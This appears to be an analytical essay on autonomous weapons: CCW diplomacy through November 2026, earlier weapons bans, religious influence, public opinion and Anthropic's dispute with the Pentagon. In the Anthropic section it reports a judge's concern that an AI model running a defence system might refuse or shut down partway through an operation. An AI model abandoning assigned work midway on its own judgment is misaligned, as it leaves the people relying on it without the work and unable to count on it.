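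Antonio Calcara and colleagues studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh to test whether drones make up for military weakness. Their paper, *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), found that drones were vulnerable to air defence and jamming and worked well only with support from other forces. In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions helped the richer side, Azerbaijan, defeat Armenia, which spent less than half as much on its armed forces. The study predates the mass use of small, cheap drones in Ukraine, which is better evidence that drones can make up for military weakness. But Ukraine also had engineers, foreign money and intelligence from its allies, and few poor countries could count on all of those.

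A weak state that buys the software for its autonomous weapons from abroad becomes dependent on the supplier, in a way the Church criticizes in other contexts. The supplier can withhold updates or refuse to add the data needed to recognize a new enemy's vehicles. Open software would reduce that dependence, and a state could then build the weapon around ordinary commercial parts.

The rules that the Red Cross and the Holy See want would still allow much of what a weaker state needs for its defence. An army trying to stop an invasion mainly has to destroy tanks, ships, aircraft and launchers. It could still use autonomous drones against those under a ban on weapons that select people as targets, as long as the ban did not cover every crewed vehicle. The Holy See's moratorium is harder to reconcile with a weaker state's defence needs, because a state that had not yet built autonomous weapons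 would have to wait while its better-armed neighbour kept its tanks and jets. Owuamanam asks for the narrower ban on weapons aimed at people, with strict limits on other autonomous weapons.

### Armed groups

The features that make these drones useful to a small state also make them useful to rebels. Owuamanam counts more than 40 countries with armed drones, up from fewer than ten in 2010, and more than 65 armed groups with some kind of drone. He therefore expects the great powers' lead to be temporary and give way to a free-for-all that nobody can govern. This is slightly inconsistent with his warning of a lasting "caste of nations", unless the great powers stay ahead while everyone else becomes more dangerous to each other, which is quite possible.

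Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters in Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and its West African branch attacked a Nigerian army base with armed drones in December 2024. Target-recognition software would let such groups attack without pilots or radio links. The software is also much harder to keep from them than a missile, because anyone with a copy can make another and the small computers that run it have civilian uses.

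Armed groups already ignore much of the law of war, and the Pentagon will not review what they build. Rich countries can protect bases and cities with radars, jammers and interceptors. A village in Borno, the north-eastern Nigerian state where the insurgency began, has none of these and would depend on soldiers who have few.

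## Whether a new treaty is needed, and what states have agreed

Governments have little control over what rebels build, but they could agree not to make, use or export certain autonomous weapons. Most say they want a treaty prohibiting this. The United States, Russia and a few others say the law of armed conflict already covers every weapon, and that each state can work out the details for itself.

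### Whether existing law is enough

The best argument for relying on existing law is that its rules concern what an attack does, whatever weapon is used. An army may not aim at civilians with a shell or a swarm of drones, and it may not use a weapon that nobody can direct at a military target. A government that released erratic munitions over a city would therefore already be breaking the law. General rules can also cover weapons that nobody predicted. Diplomats who had written a detailed treaty in 2014 might not have foreseen cheap drones that switch to software control when an enemy jams them. A list of forbidden features could do harm, because lawyers may treat whatever is missing from it as permitted.

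Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, also requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether existing international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The Russian delegate said at the September 2026 preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing argument for adding preventive restrictions, according to the unofficial United Nations transcript.

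Supporters of a treaty accept that the existing rules apply, but object that those rules don't specify how much a person must know before a weapon strikes. Under the same rules, a Pentagon lawyer might let a commander send a loitering munition into a zone ten kilometres across for two hours if reconnaissance had found no civilians there, while the ICRC would insist on much tighter limits.

Article 36 does not settle whether a new treaty is needed, because each government reviews its own weapons, usually in secret. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, although the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy.

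Campaigners also complain that nobody enforces existing law. They are often right, but this is a weaker reason for a new treaty, since a government that ignores the rule on distinguishing civilians from combatants could also ignore a rule on human control. The CCW has no inspectors or court. A treaty would help mainly by making some violations easier to recognise. If it banned autonomous weapons that target people, investigators would not have to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage to apply the ban.

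### Inspecting software

Arms-control inspectors have usually counted objects. Under New START, a nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted the warheads on selected missiles. But whether a human controls an autonomous weapon may depend on a setting, and the owner can load different software after the inspectors leave without changing how the weapon looks.

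Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and check it again on a later visit. A match would show that the munition they inspected had the approved version that day. They would need extensive tests or the source code to learn what that version does. But on the last day of the expert talks, Türkiye's delegate said that nobody should read the agreed text as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript.

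Investigators can learn what a weapon was able to do by examining its wreckage. Ukrainian intelligence, for example, took apart captured V2U drones and published details of the computers inside them. But wreckage usually doesn't show whether an operator chose the target in a given attack. For that, investigators need the weapon owner's logs, which a government accused of a war crime has a strong motive to withhold or alter.

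An agreement without inspections can fail badly. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme. Most of the law of war also has no inspectors, yet many armies usually spare prisoners because they train soldiers to do so and want the enemy to do the same. An unverified rule is more likely to last if breaking it brings only a small advantage. Secretly keeping the ability to hunt radars behind an enemy's jammers might decide a battle. The ability to pick out individual soldiers would probably matter less, but the use of small piloted drones to chase single infantrymen in Ukraine suggests that armies would not give it up easily.

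### The votes in New York

Supporters of new rules have won votes in the General Assembly by large margins. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons and three voted against it: Russia, Belarus and North Korea. A year later the vote was 164 to six. The United States, which had voted in favour in 2024, voted against, as did Israel.

In autumn 2026, 163 states voted in favour in the First Committee, where the Assembly's members consider disarmament resolutions before the final vote. That was up from 156 in the committee the year before. The ICRC, quoted by Anews, described the 2026 resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

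The United States and Russia both favour national guidelines over binding international rules, according to Reuters. Russia's delegate also told the September meeting that discussing the subject outside the CCW would be counterproductive.

Support for a binding treaty is most consistent in Latin America, the Caribbean and Africa. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for one at a conference in Costa Rica in 2023, and the African members of the CCW backed one as a group in March 2026. Asia is divided, with Pakistan in favour of a treaty and India against negotiating one now. European positions are less clear. Austria, Belgium and Ireland want negotiations. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on *The Guardian*'s coverage, lists Britain, France and Germany among the states that argued for a non-binding agreement in November, but also says that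 European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one. Both could be true if those three would accept a binding text later but did not want to commit to one in advance.

The size of the majority depends on what states are supporting:

| What states supported | Number of states |
|---|---:|
| General Assembly resolution, December 2024 | 166 |
| General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | 164 |
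| First Committee resolution, autumn 2026 | 163 |
| A binding treaty in general, by September 2026 | 130 |
| Binding rules, at the November 2026 conference | about 100 |
| Negotiations based on the experts' text, by September 2026 | 76 |

The figures of 130 and 76 come from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Automated Decision Research is the monitoring project of Stop Killer Robots, so it has an interest in high totals, but it names the 76 states. Seventy of them belong to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties. Of the 26 countries that spoke most in the March talks, the project found 13 in favour of a binding treaty, eight against and five undeclared. Opponents are much more common among the governments that do most of the drafting than in the Assembly, where voting for a resolution commits a government to very little.

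### The experts' text of September 2026

The experts' final report is dated 4 September, although the delegates finished in the early hours of the 5th. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, had "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device for working past a deadline without officially missing it. The report is not binding and contains elements for a possible instrument. The experts recommended that the November conference endorse these elements and decide how the work should continue.

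Paragraph 25 characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, Sari argues that the new wording could cover much more. In a network of sensors and launchers, one drone may spot a lorry, a distant computer may classify it and a third machine may fire, and these roles can change by the minute. Any component that could contribute might then count as part of a weapon and need a legal review. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed.

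This could bring some targeting software under the rules, but presumably not a network in which an officer approves each strike.

The central provision on human control is paragraph 36. Presenting the report, in den Bosch described the paragraph as requiring "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, with measures that specify how people exercise them. The draft circulated in July had four such measures, including a responsible chain of command and a way to switch the weapon off, and the ICRC (2026) valued them as practical guidance.

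Word order may matter. The ICRC had written of "human judgement and control" in the draft. A government could argue that "human" in "control and human judgment" describes only the judgment, so that limits built into the software count as control. The chair did not suggest this reading, and Human Rights Watch still understands the text to require human control.

A bigger uncertainty is when people have to exercise control. In 2025 the chair asked delegates whether people could do so before the system selects a target, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks closely. Türkiye answered on the last day that paragraph 36(d) permits autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters authorised beforehand by a human. On a broad version of that reading, the commander exercises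 control by approving the zone, the two hours and the target profile. Austria, which insists that humans must always remain in control, could read the same paragraph and want much tighter limits.

The final text no longer mentions predictability or explainability, but the chair said that its measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. Testers might meet this requirement by measuring how often a munition confuses lorries with launchers in towns, in snow and on sand, even if they could not say why. Those error rates would help a commander decide where to use the munition, but would do little to help an investigator explain a particular death.

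Türkiye also stated for the record that "must" in the text only restates obligations each state already has. If so, Türkiye took on no new obligations by agreeing. The elements do not include a ban on weapons that target people, which the ICRC (2026) had asked states to include in any future treaty. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but thought the remaining common ground was a solid basis for negotiations.

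### The mandate of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November under a Swiss president, Julien Thöni. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument, according to Khaama Press. The Holy See submitted a paper supporting a treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the seven countries' proposal, and under the consensus rule any one of them could block it.

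Russia led the opposition. In Antena 3's account, diplomats accused it of obstructing the talks in bad faith from the first day, but thought the Americans wanted a text everyone could accept. Avvenire's *A Ginevra un'Intesa di facciata sui killer robot* (2026) reports that Russia's objections to outside observers delayed the work, and that delegates then negotiated behind closed doors. The quarrels over procedure also kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing protocols. Reaching Critical Will records that the CCW's annual meeting in 2025 had already skipped the general debate and lasted 31 minutes.

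The delegates reached a compromise early on Saturday 21 November. Thöni told reporters that some had refused to accept the word "negotiate", so they settled on "develop", according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. Other accounts give the word as "elaborate". Under the two-year mandate, which requires consensus, the expert group is to produce an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Thöni said it could be binding, non-binding or a mixture of the two.

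Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry called this result a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots described it as the lowest common denominator. Each description has some merit. Under its previous mandate, from 2023, the group could formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument", and it now has to write the instrument itself. The United States and Russia have agreed to take part in that work but not that it should end in a treaty, and either can block one in 2028 as easily as in 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said only that the path to a binding instrument was "still open".

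### Blinding lasers as a precedent

The CCW has banned a weapon before armies used it widely. In the early 1990s, several countries were developing lasers that could blind soldiers. A Chinese company was offering one for sale in 1995, and the US Army was working on a laser that soldiers could mount on a rifle. That October, states adopted a protocol that forbids them to use laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to transfer them to anyone. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle laser the same month. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the protocol.

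The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons is a good answer to the claim that general rules make specific ones unnecessary. The law already prohibited weapons that cause superfluous injury, but governments disagreed about whether blinding a soldier was worse than killing him. They settled the question by writing a rule for this one weapon, which they adopted by consensus with the major powers taking part.

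The ban on blinding lasers is a much weaker precedent for autonomous weapons as a whole. Few armies thought they needed blinding lasers, and armies could keep the lasers they needed for measuring distances and guiding bombs. The protocol does not prohibit blinding as a side effect of the lawful use of a laser. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, are already in service, and the largest military powers are basing plans on them. Doctors can also recognise a laser injury, but they cannot tell from a body whether a person or a program chose the target.

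The laser ban also defines its weapons differently, by what their designers intended. The Geneva experts considered this approach for autonomous weapons but rejected it and chose to define them by what a system can do, partly because a change of software can turn one kind of weapon into another. A broad test of capability suits a text that only regulates weapons, but governments are unlikely to accept a ban on everything the test covers. The laser ban is therefore most useful as a precedent for a narrow ban, such as one on weapons designed or used to target people, and offers very little support for a general standard of human control.

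States last banned a whole class of weapon through the CCW in 1995. Their most recent protocol, from 2003, deals with unexploded munitions left after a war.

### A treaty outside the CCW

Governments that tire of consensus can negotiate through the General Assembly, where a majority decides, or a group of them can hold its own conference, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Francesco Vignarca, of the Italian Peace and Disarmament Network, told Avvenire that campaigners would now press governments to explore both options.

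The UN General Assembly can adopt a treaty that has been blocked elsewhere, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. A few days later its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to three. They could do this because they had a finished treaty, which nobody yet has for autonomous weapons.

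Supporters negotiating a treaty outside the CCW could restore what the experts deleted in September and add the ban on targeting people. They could also cover the police, whom a CCW instrument limited to humanitarian law would leave out. But the states with the most advanced weapons would probably stay away. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

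The landmine ban is the more encouraging case, because it achieved a lot without the United States, Russia or China. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the open trade in mines almost ended. Governments that never joined came under pressure to justify keeping theirs. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they were leaving, because they feared an invasion by Russia, which had never accepted the ban. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure to leave if they bordered a country that used such weapons freely.

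A ban limited to weapons that target people would probably survive that strain better than a ban on all autonomous weapons. Estonia would have little reason to sign the broader ban while Russia stayed out.

The November mandate also allows governments that dislike the idea of a separate treaty to say, until 2028, that the experts in Geneva should finish first. Britain argued in September that the CCW was uniquely suited to the work, and many of the treaty's supporters would rather keep the major powers in the talks for two more years than start without them. If they wait, armies will have bought many more of these weapons by the time negotiations begin.

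## What religious positions have changed in policy, companies and public opinion

Many governments, companies and voters agree with religious leaders about autonomous weapons, but this does not show that religious leaders persuaded them. Austria may want a treaty for the reasons the Red Cross gives, and an engineer may refuse to build a weapon because the software is unreliable. The best evidence of influence would be a government or company that changed its position after a religious appeal and cited the appeal as a reason. Such cases are rare. It is much easier to find officials who praise religious leaders or invite them to speak but do not do what they ask.

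### Officials who listened

When Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, invited Pope Francis to the G7 summit of June 2024, she predicted that he would make a decisive contribution to rules for AI. Francis asked the leaders to ban lethal autonomous weapons. In their communiqué, they instead encouraged more states to endorse two voluntary documents, the American political declaration and the REAIM call to action. Officials had presumably drafted most of the communiqué before he spoke.

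Church of England bishops sit in Britain's House of Lords. Christopher Cocksworth, who called these weapons a "unique menace", served on its committee on AI in weapon systems. In December 2023 the committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government replied that it did not intend to. Even if it had agreed, nobody could have attributed the decision to one bishop among a dozen or so members.

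JD Vance, the American vice president and a Catholic convert, told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that the Church was equipped to give moral leadership on AI and the American government was not. A year later Pope Leo XIV issued his encyclical on AI, but the Trump administration did not adopt the encyclical's position on weapons.

Religious influence is harder to judge in Geneva, because the Holy See, the ICRC and dozens of governments made similar requests there. There is little sign of it in the outcomes, since states dropped the reference to ethics from the draft and did not grant the negotiating mandate the Holy See wanted.

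### Leo XIV and Donald Trump

Leo, the first pope from the United States, criticised the war on Iran from its early weeks. In April, Trump wrote on social media that the pope was weak on crime and terrible for foreign policy. Leo told journalists he had no fear of the Trump administration, and Vance advised him to be careful when he talked about theology.

Trump and Leo also want different things from military AI. Trump signed his June memorandum on AI in national security eleven days after Leo released his encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. Leo would agree with the memorandum's call for reliable and controllable systems, but the Pentagon had set similar conditions since 2012, so there is no obvious sign that the encyclical influenced it. Over the following months, the administration planned a command for autonomous warfare and opposed binding rules in Geneva.

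No public evidence suggests that Leo changed American policy on the war or the weapons. The quarrel may even have made it harder for Republicans to support his views on AI, because agreeing with the pope could now look like siding against the president.

### Realists and two earlier bans

Realist scholars of international relations would have expected this. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), John Mearsheimer argued that institutions largely reflect the distribution of power and have little independent effect on what states do. On this view, governments give up only the weapons they do not need, whatever churches think.

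The political scientist Richard Price gave the main reply in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), his study of the landmine campaign. Armies had treated anti-personnel mines as ordinary equipment for decades, and then most governments renounced them within a few years. Price thinks campaigners changed what governments wanted. They publicised the injuries to civilians, linked mines to weapons people already found abhorrent, and made officials defend a practice nobody had asked them to defend before.

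Churches were part of that campaign but did not start it. Six secular organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. In Cambodia, the Jesuit Refugee Service worked with survivors who became campaigners. One of them, Tun Channareth, a former soldier who had lost both legs, helped accept the campaign's Nobel Peace Prize in 1997. The Holy See signed the treaty that December and ratified it two months later. Governments credit the Red Cross, the campaign and other non-governmental organisations in the treaty's preamble, but do not mention churches.

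They also had a military reason to agree. In a 1996 study for the ICRC, a retired British brigadier, Patrick Blagden, found little evidence that anti-personnel mines had decided battles, and dozens of officers endorsed his conclusions. Realists can therefore say that armies gave up a weapon they could do without.

Still, the ban probably saved many lives. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from roughly 9,000 in 1999 to under 3,500 in 2013, though clearance work and the end of several wars contributed, and the number has since risen. The stigma against mines also influenced the United States, which never joined the ban. In 2014 it renounced anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. Donald Trump cancelled that policy in 2020. Joe Biden restored it in 2022, but in 2024 he approved sending mines to Ukraine to help it defend itself against Russia.

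Religious influence is easier to document in the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The World Council of Churches, Pax Christi and Soka Gakkai campaigned for it, and the Holy See signed and ratified it on the day it opened for signature. The preamble contains the clearest acknowledgement of religious help in any weapons treaty, recognising the efforts of "religious leaders" alongside those of the Red Cross, parliamentarians and survivors of the atomic bombings.

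But the governments that gave this credit had no nuclear weapons to give up, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty. Leo admits in paragraph 194 of his encyclical that the treaty risks remaining symbolic. It has had modest effects elsewhere. For instance, the Dutch pension fund ABP cited the United Nations vote when it announced in January 2018 that it would sell its shares in nuclear weapons makers.

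The two bans fit the realists' account of powerful states and Price's account of most others. Religious campaigners have helped to build large coalitions of governments that had little to lose from a ban. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban than mines because armies expect to need them more each year.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also refuse to supply a weapon that its government is free to buy, as Anthropic, the maker of Claude, did in early 2026. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the negotiations. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit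 "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave mainly technical reasons. He told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and said that the company deferred to the Pentagon's operational expertise. But Anthropic gave moral reasons too, saying that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". On 26 February, Amodei wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested.

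The Pentagon held that a private supplier must not have a veto over lawful operations. At a meeting on 24 February Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The "supply chain risk" label is meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems.

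On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and in early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk.

He did so under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. She found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or alter a model once the Pentagon had installed it, so the company had no technical way to enforce its two limits. She also noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

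On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas thought that Anthropic could enforce its limits by training them into the model. He found it reasonable to worry that a critical defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI shutting down during an operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

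Katsas's worry is serious, because a commander has to know before a battle whether the software will work, and troops could die if it refused a task halfway through. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), by a lawyer at the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, makes a similar argument about suppliers who reserve control over lawful military uses. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. The courts have to decide whether the Pentagon could also penalise Anthropic as a security threat, which does not depend on whether autonomous weapons are wrong.

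Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. As of early December, the court does not seem to have decided, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its contracts.

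Michael repeated on CNBC on 20 November that the company was "definitely" a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports his complaint that the company's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two exclusions in Lin's account.

Nothing in this history shows that religion influenced Anthropic's decision. Both limits were in the company's terms before the dispute, and months before the encyclical. There is no mention of a religious source for them in Lin's account of the negotiations. The refusal also did little to restrict autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon could use the suppliers that had not objected.

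### What the Catholic theologians argued

Religious scholars joined the dispute after Anthropic had refused. Fourteen Catholic theologians, philosophers and ethicists announced their support for the company on 13 March, according to OSV News' *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists back Anthropic in government AI showdown*. Three days later they sent the D.C. Circuit a friend-of-the-court brief, which lets people outside a case offer judges an argument. They wrote as individuals and did not claim to speak for the Church.

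The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) base their brief on just war theory, which Leo called outdated two months later. They argue that for an act of war to be permissible, a human must judge whether that particular use of force is proportionate and spares non-combatants. They say such judgements require prudence and are "not mere pattern matching", so an autonomous weapon fails the test by definition. One of them, Charles Camosy, told Crux that "war is a human activity" (*Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic*, 2026).

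If the scholars are right, a just war thinker can reject killing by machines without relying on premises about conscience from elsewhere in Catholic teaching, because just war theory itself requires a human judge. They use the word "particular" to rule out the military lawyers' reply that the commander judges at launch, but they do not explain why a judgement about a small, well-studied zone is not particular enough.

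On surveillance, they appeal to the dignity of private relationships and to subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that the smallest competent body should make decisions. Mass surveillance moves the power to watch and judge people from their own communities to a distant authority.

Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons that are not yet reliable, but the scholars say they would reject even a perfectly reliable one. They still use the argument from reliability, contrasting current AI with the self-driving cars of Waymo, which expects them to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. If Claude became reliable enough, Anthropic might lift its limit, and the scholars would then oppose the company.

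Other religious groups also supported Anthropic. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of mostly religious investors, and the Faith Family Technology Network. The judges accepted the Catholic scholars' first brief, then ruled against Anthropic on grounds of procurement and constitutional law. The brief put the Catholic argument on the public record but had no visible effect on the result. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the scholars returned in October to support a rehearing.

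### A founder at the Vatican

Christopher Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, attended the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas* in May. Critics of such invitations think they give a company unearned moral credit. Moral credit would certainly have been useful to Anthropic, which was fighting the government in court and preparing for the public share sale it held in November.

The criticism is persuasive because Anthropic's limits are much looser than Leo's. It offered the Pentagon terms that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a *Washington Post* report that the Pentagon continued to use Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, a war that Leo condemned. Adevărul's Romanian report *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites Al Jazeera as saying that American forces also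 used it in the January operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Someone who saw only a photograph of the launch could easily think the pope approved of the company's military work.

The Church can answer that persuasion is its only power over AI companies, and that it cannot persuade engineers it refuses to meet. Leo's encyclical also does not give developers blanket approval. Anthropic's refusal was more than good publicity, since the company says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business. But Anthropic refused three months before Olah went to the Vatican, so his visit did not prompt the refusal. The invitation would be easier to justify if Anthropic later tightened its rules on targeting because of what Church leaders had told it, but nothing public shows that it has.

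### What the public thinks

Polls usually find that most people oppose autonomous weapons. In late 2020 the polling company Ipsos questioned about 19,000 adults in 28 countries for the campaign against them. It described systems that would select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike today's drones, and asked how people felt about using them in war. Sixty-one per cent were opposed, 21 per cent in favour and the rest unsure. Among opponents, 66 per cent agreed that such weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, a view very close to the Catholic position. But Ipsos ran the survey online, and internet users in poorer countries tend to be richer and better educated than average. The question also did not mention any possible advantage of the weapons.

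In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz varied the circumstances he described to Americans. They became much more willing to use autonomous weapons if this would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them if other countries or armed groups were doing so.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, directly tested whether accuracy affects attitudes to autonomous weapons, using a survey experiment with a large American sample. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed that the machine made more mistakes than a system under human control. The paper found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity made people more likely to oppose the weapons. Many people who tell a pollster that machines should never kill may therefore be worried mainly about errors, and better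 software could win them over. It would not persuade someone who shares Heyns's view, but such people seem to be a minority.

No good data seem to exist on whether religious belief predicts opposition. National figures suggest no simple pattern. In the Ipsos poll, opposition was highest in Sweden, one of the least religious countries surveyed, and nearly as high in Turkey, while India, which is very religious, was unusually favourable. But comparisons between countries cannot show what believers within each country think. A proper study would ask people their denomination and how often they attend worship, then vary the machine's accuracy to see whether believers were less willing than non-believers to change their minds.

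No one appears to have measured opinion on these weapons before and after Leo's encyclical. The nearest evidence concerns *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. Nan Li and colleagues (2016) analysed a survey of 2,755 Americans and found that people who had heard of it were not more worried about climate change overall. Liberals who had heard of it were more concerned and conservatives were less concerned, and conservative Catholics who had heard of it rated the pope less credible on the subject. Americans may well divide over Leo's views on weapons in the same way, especially since Trump has attacked him by name.
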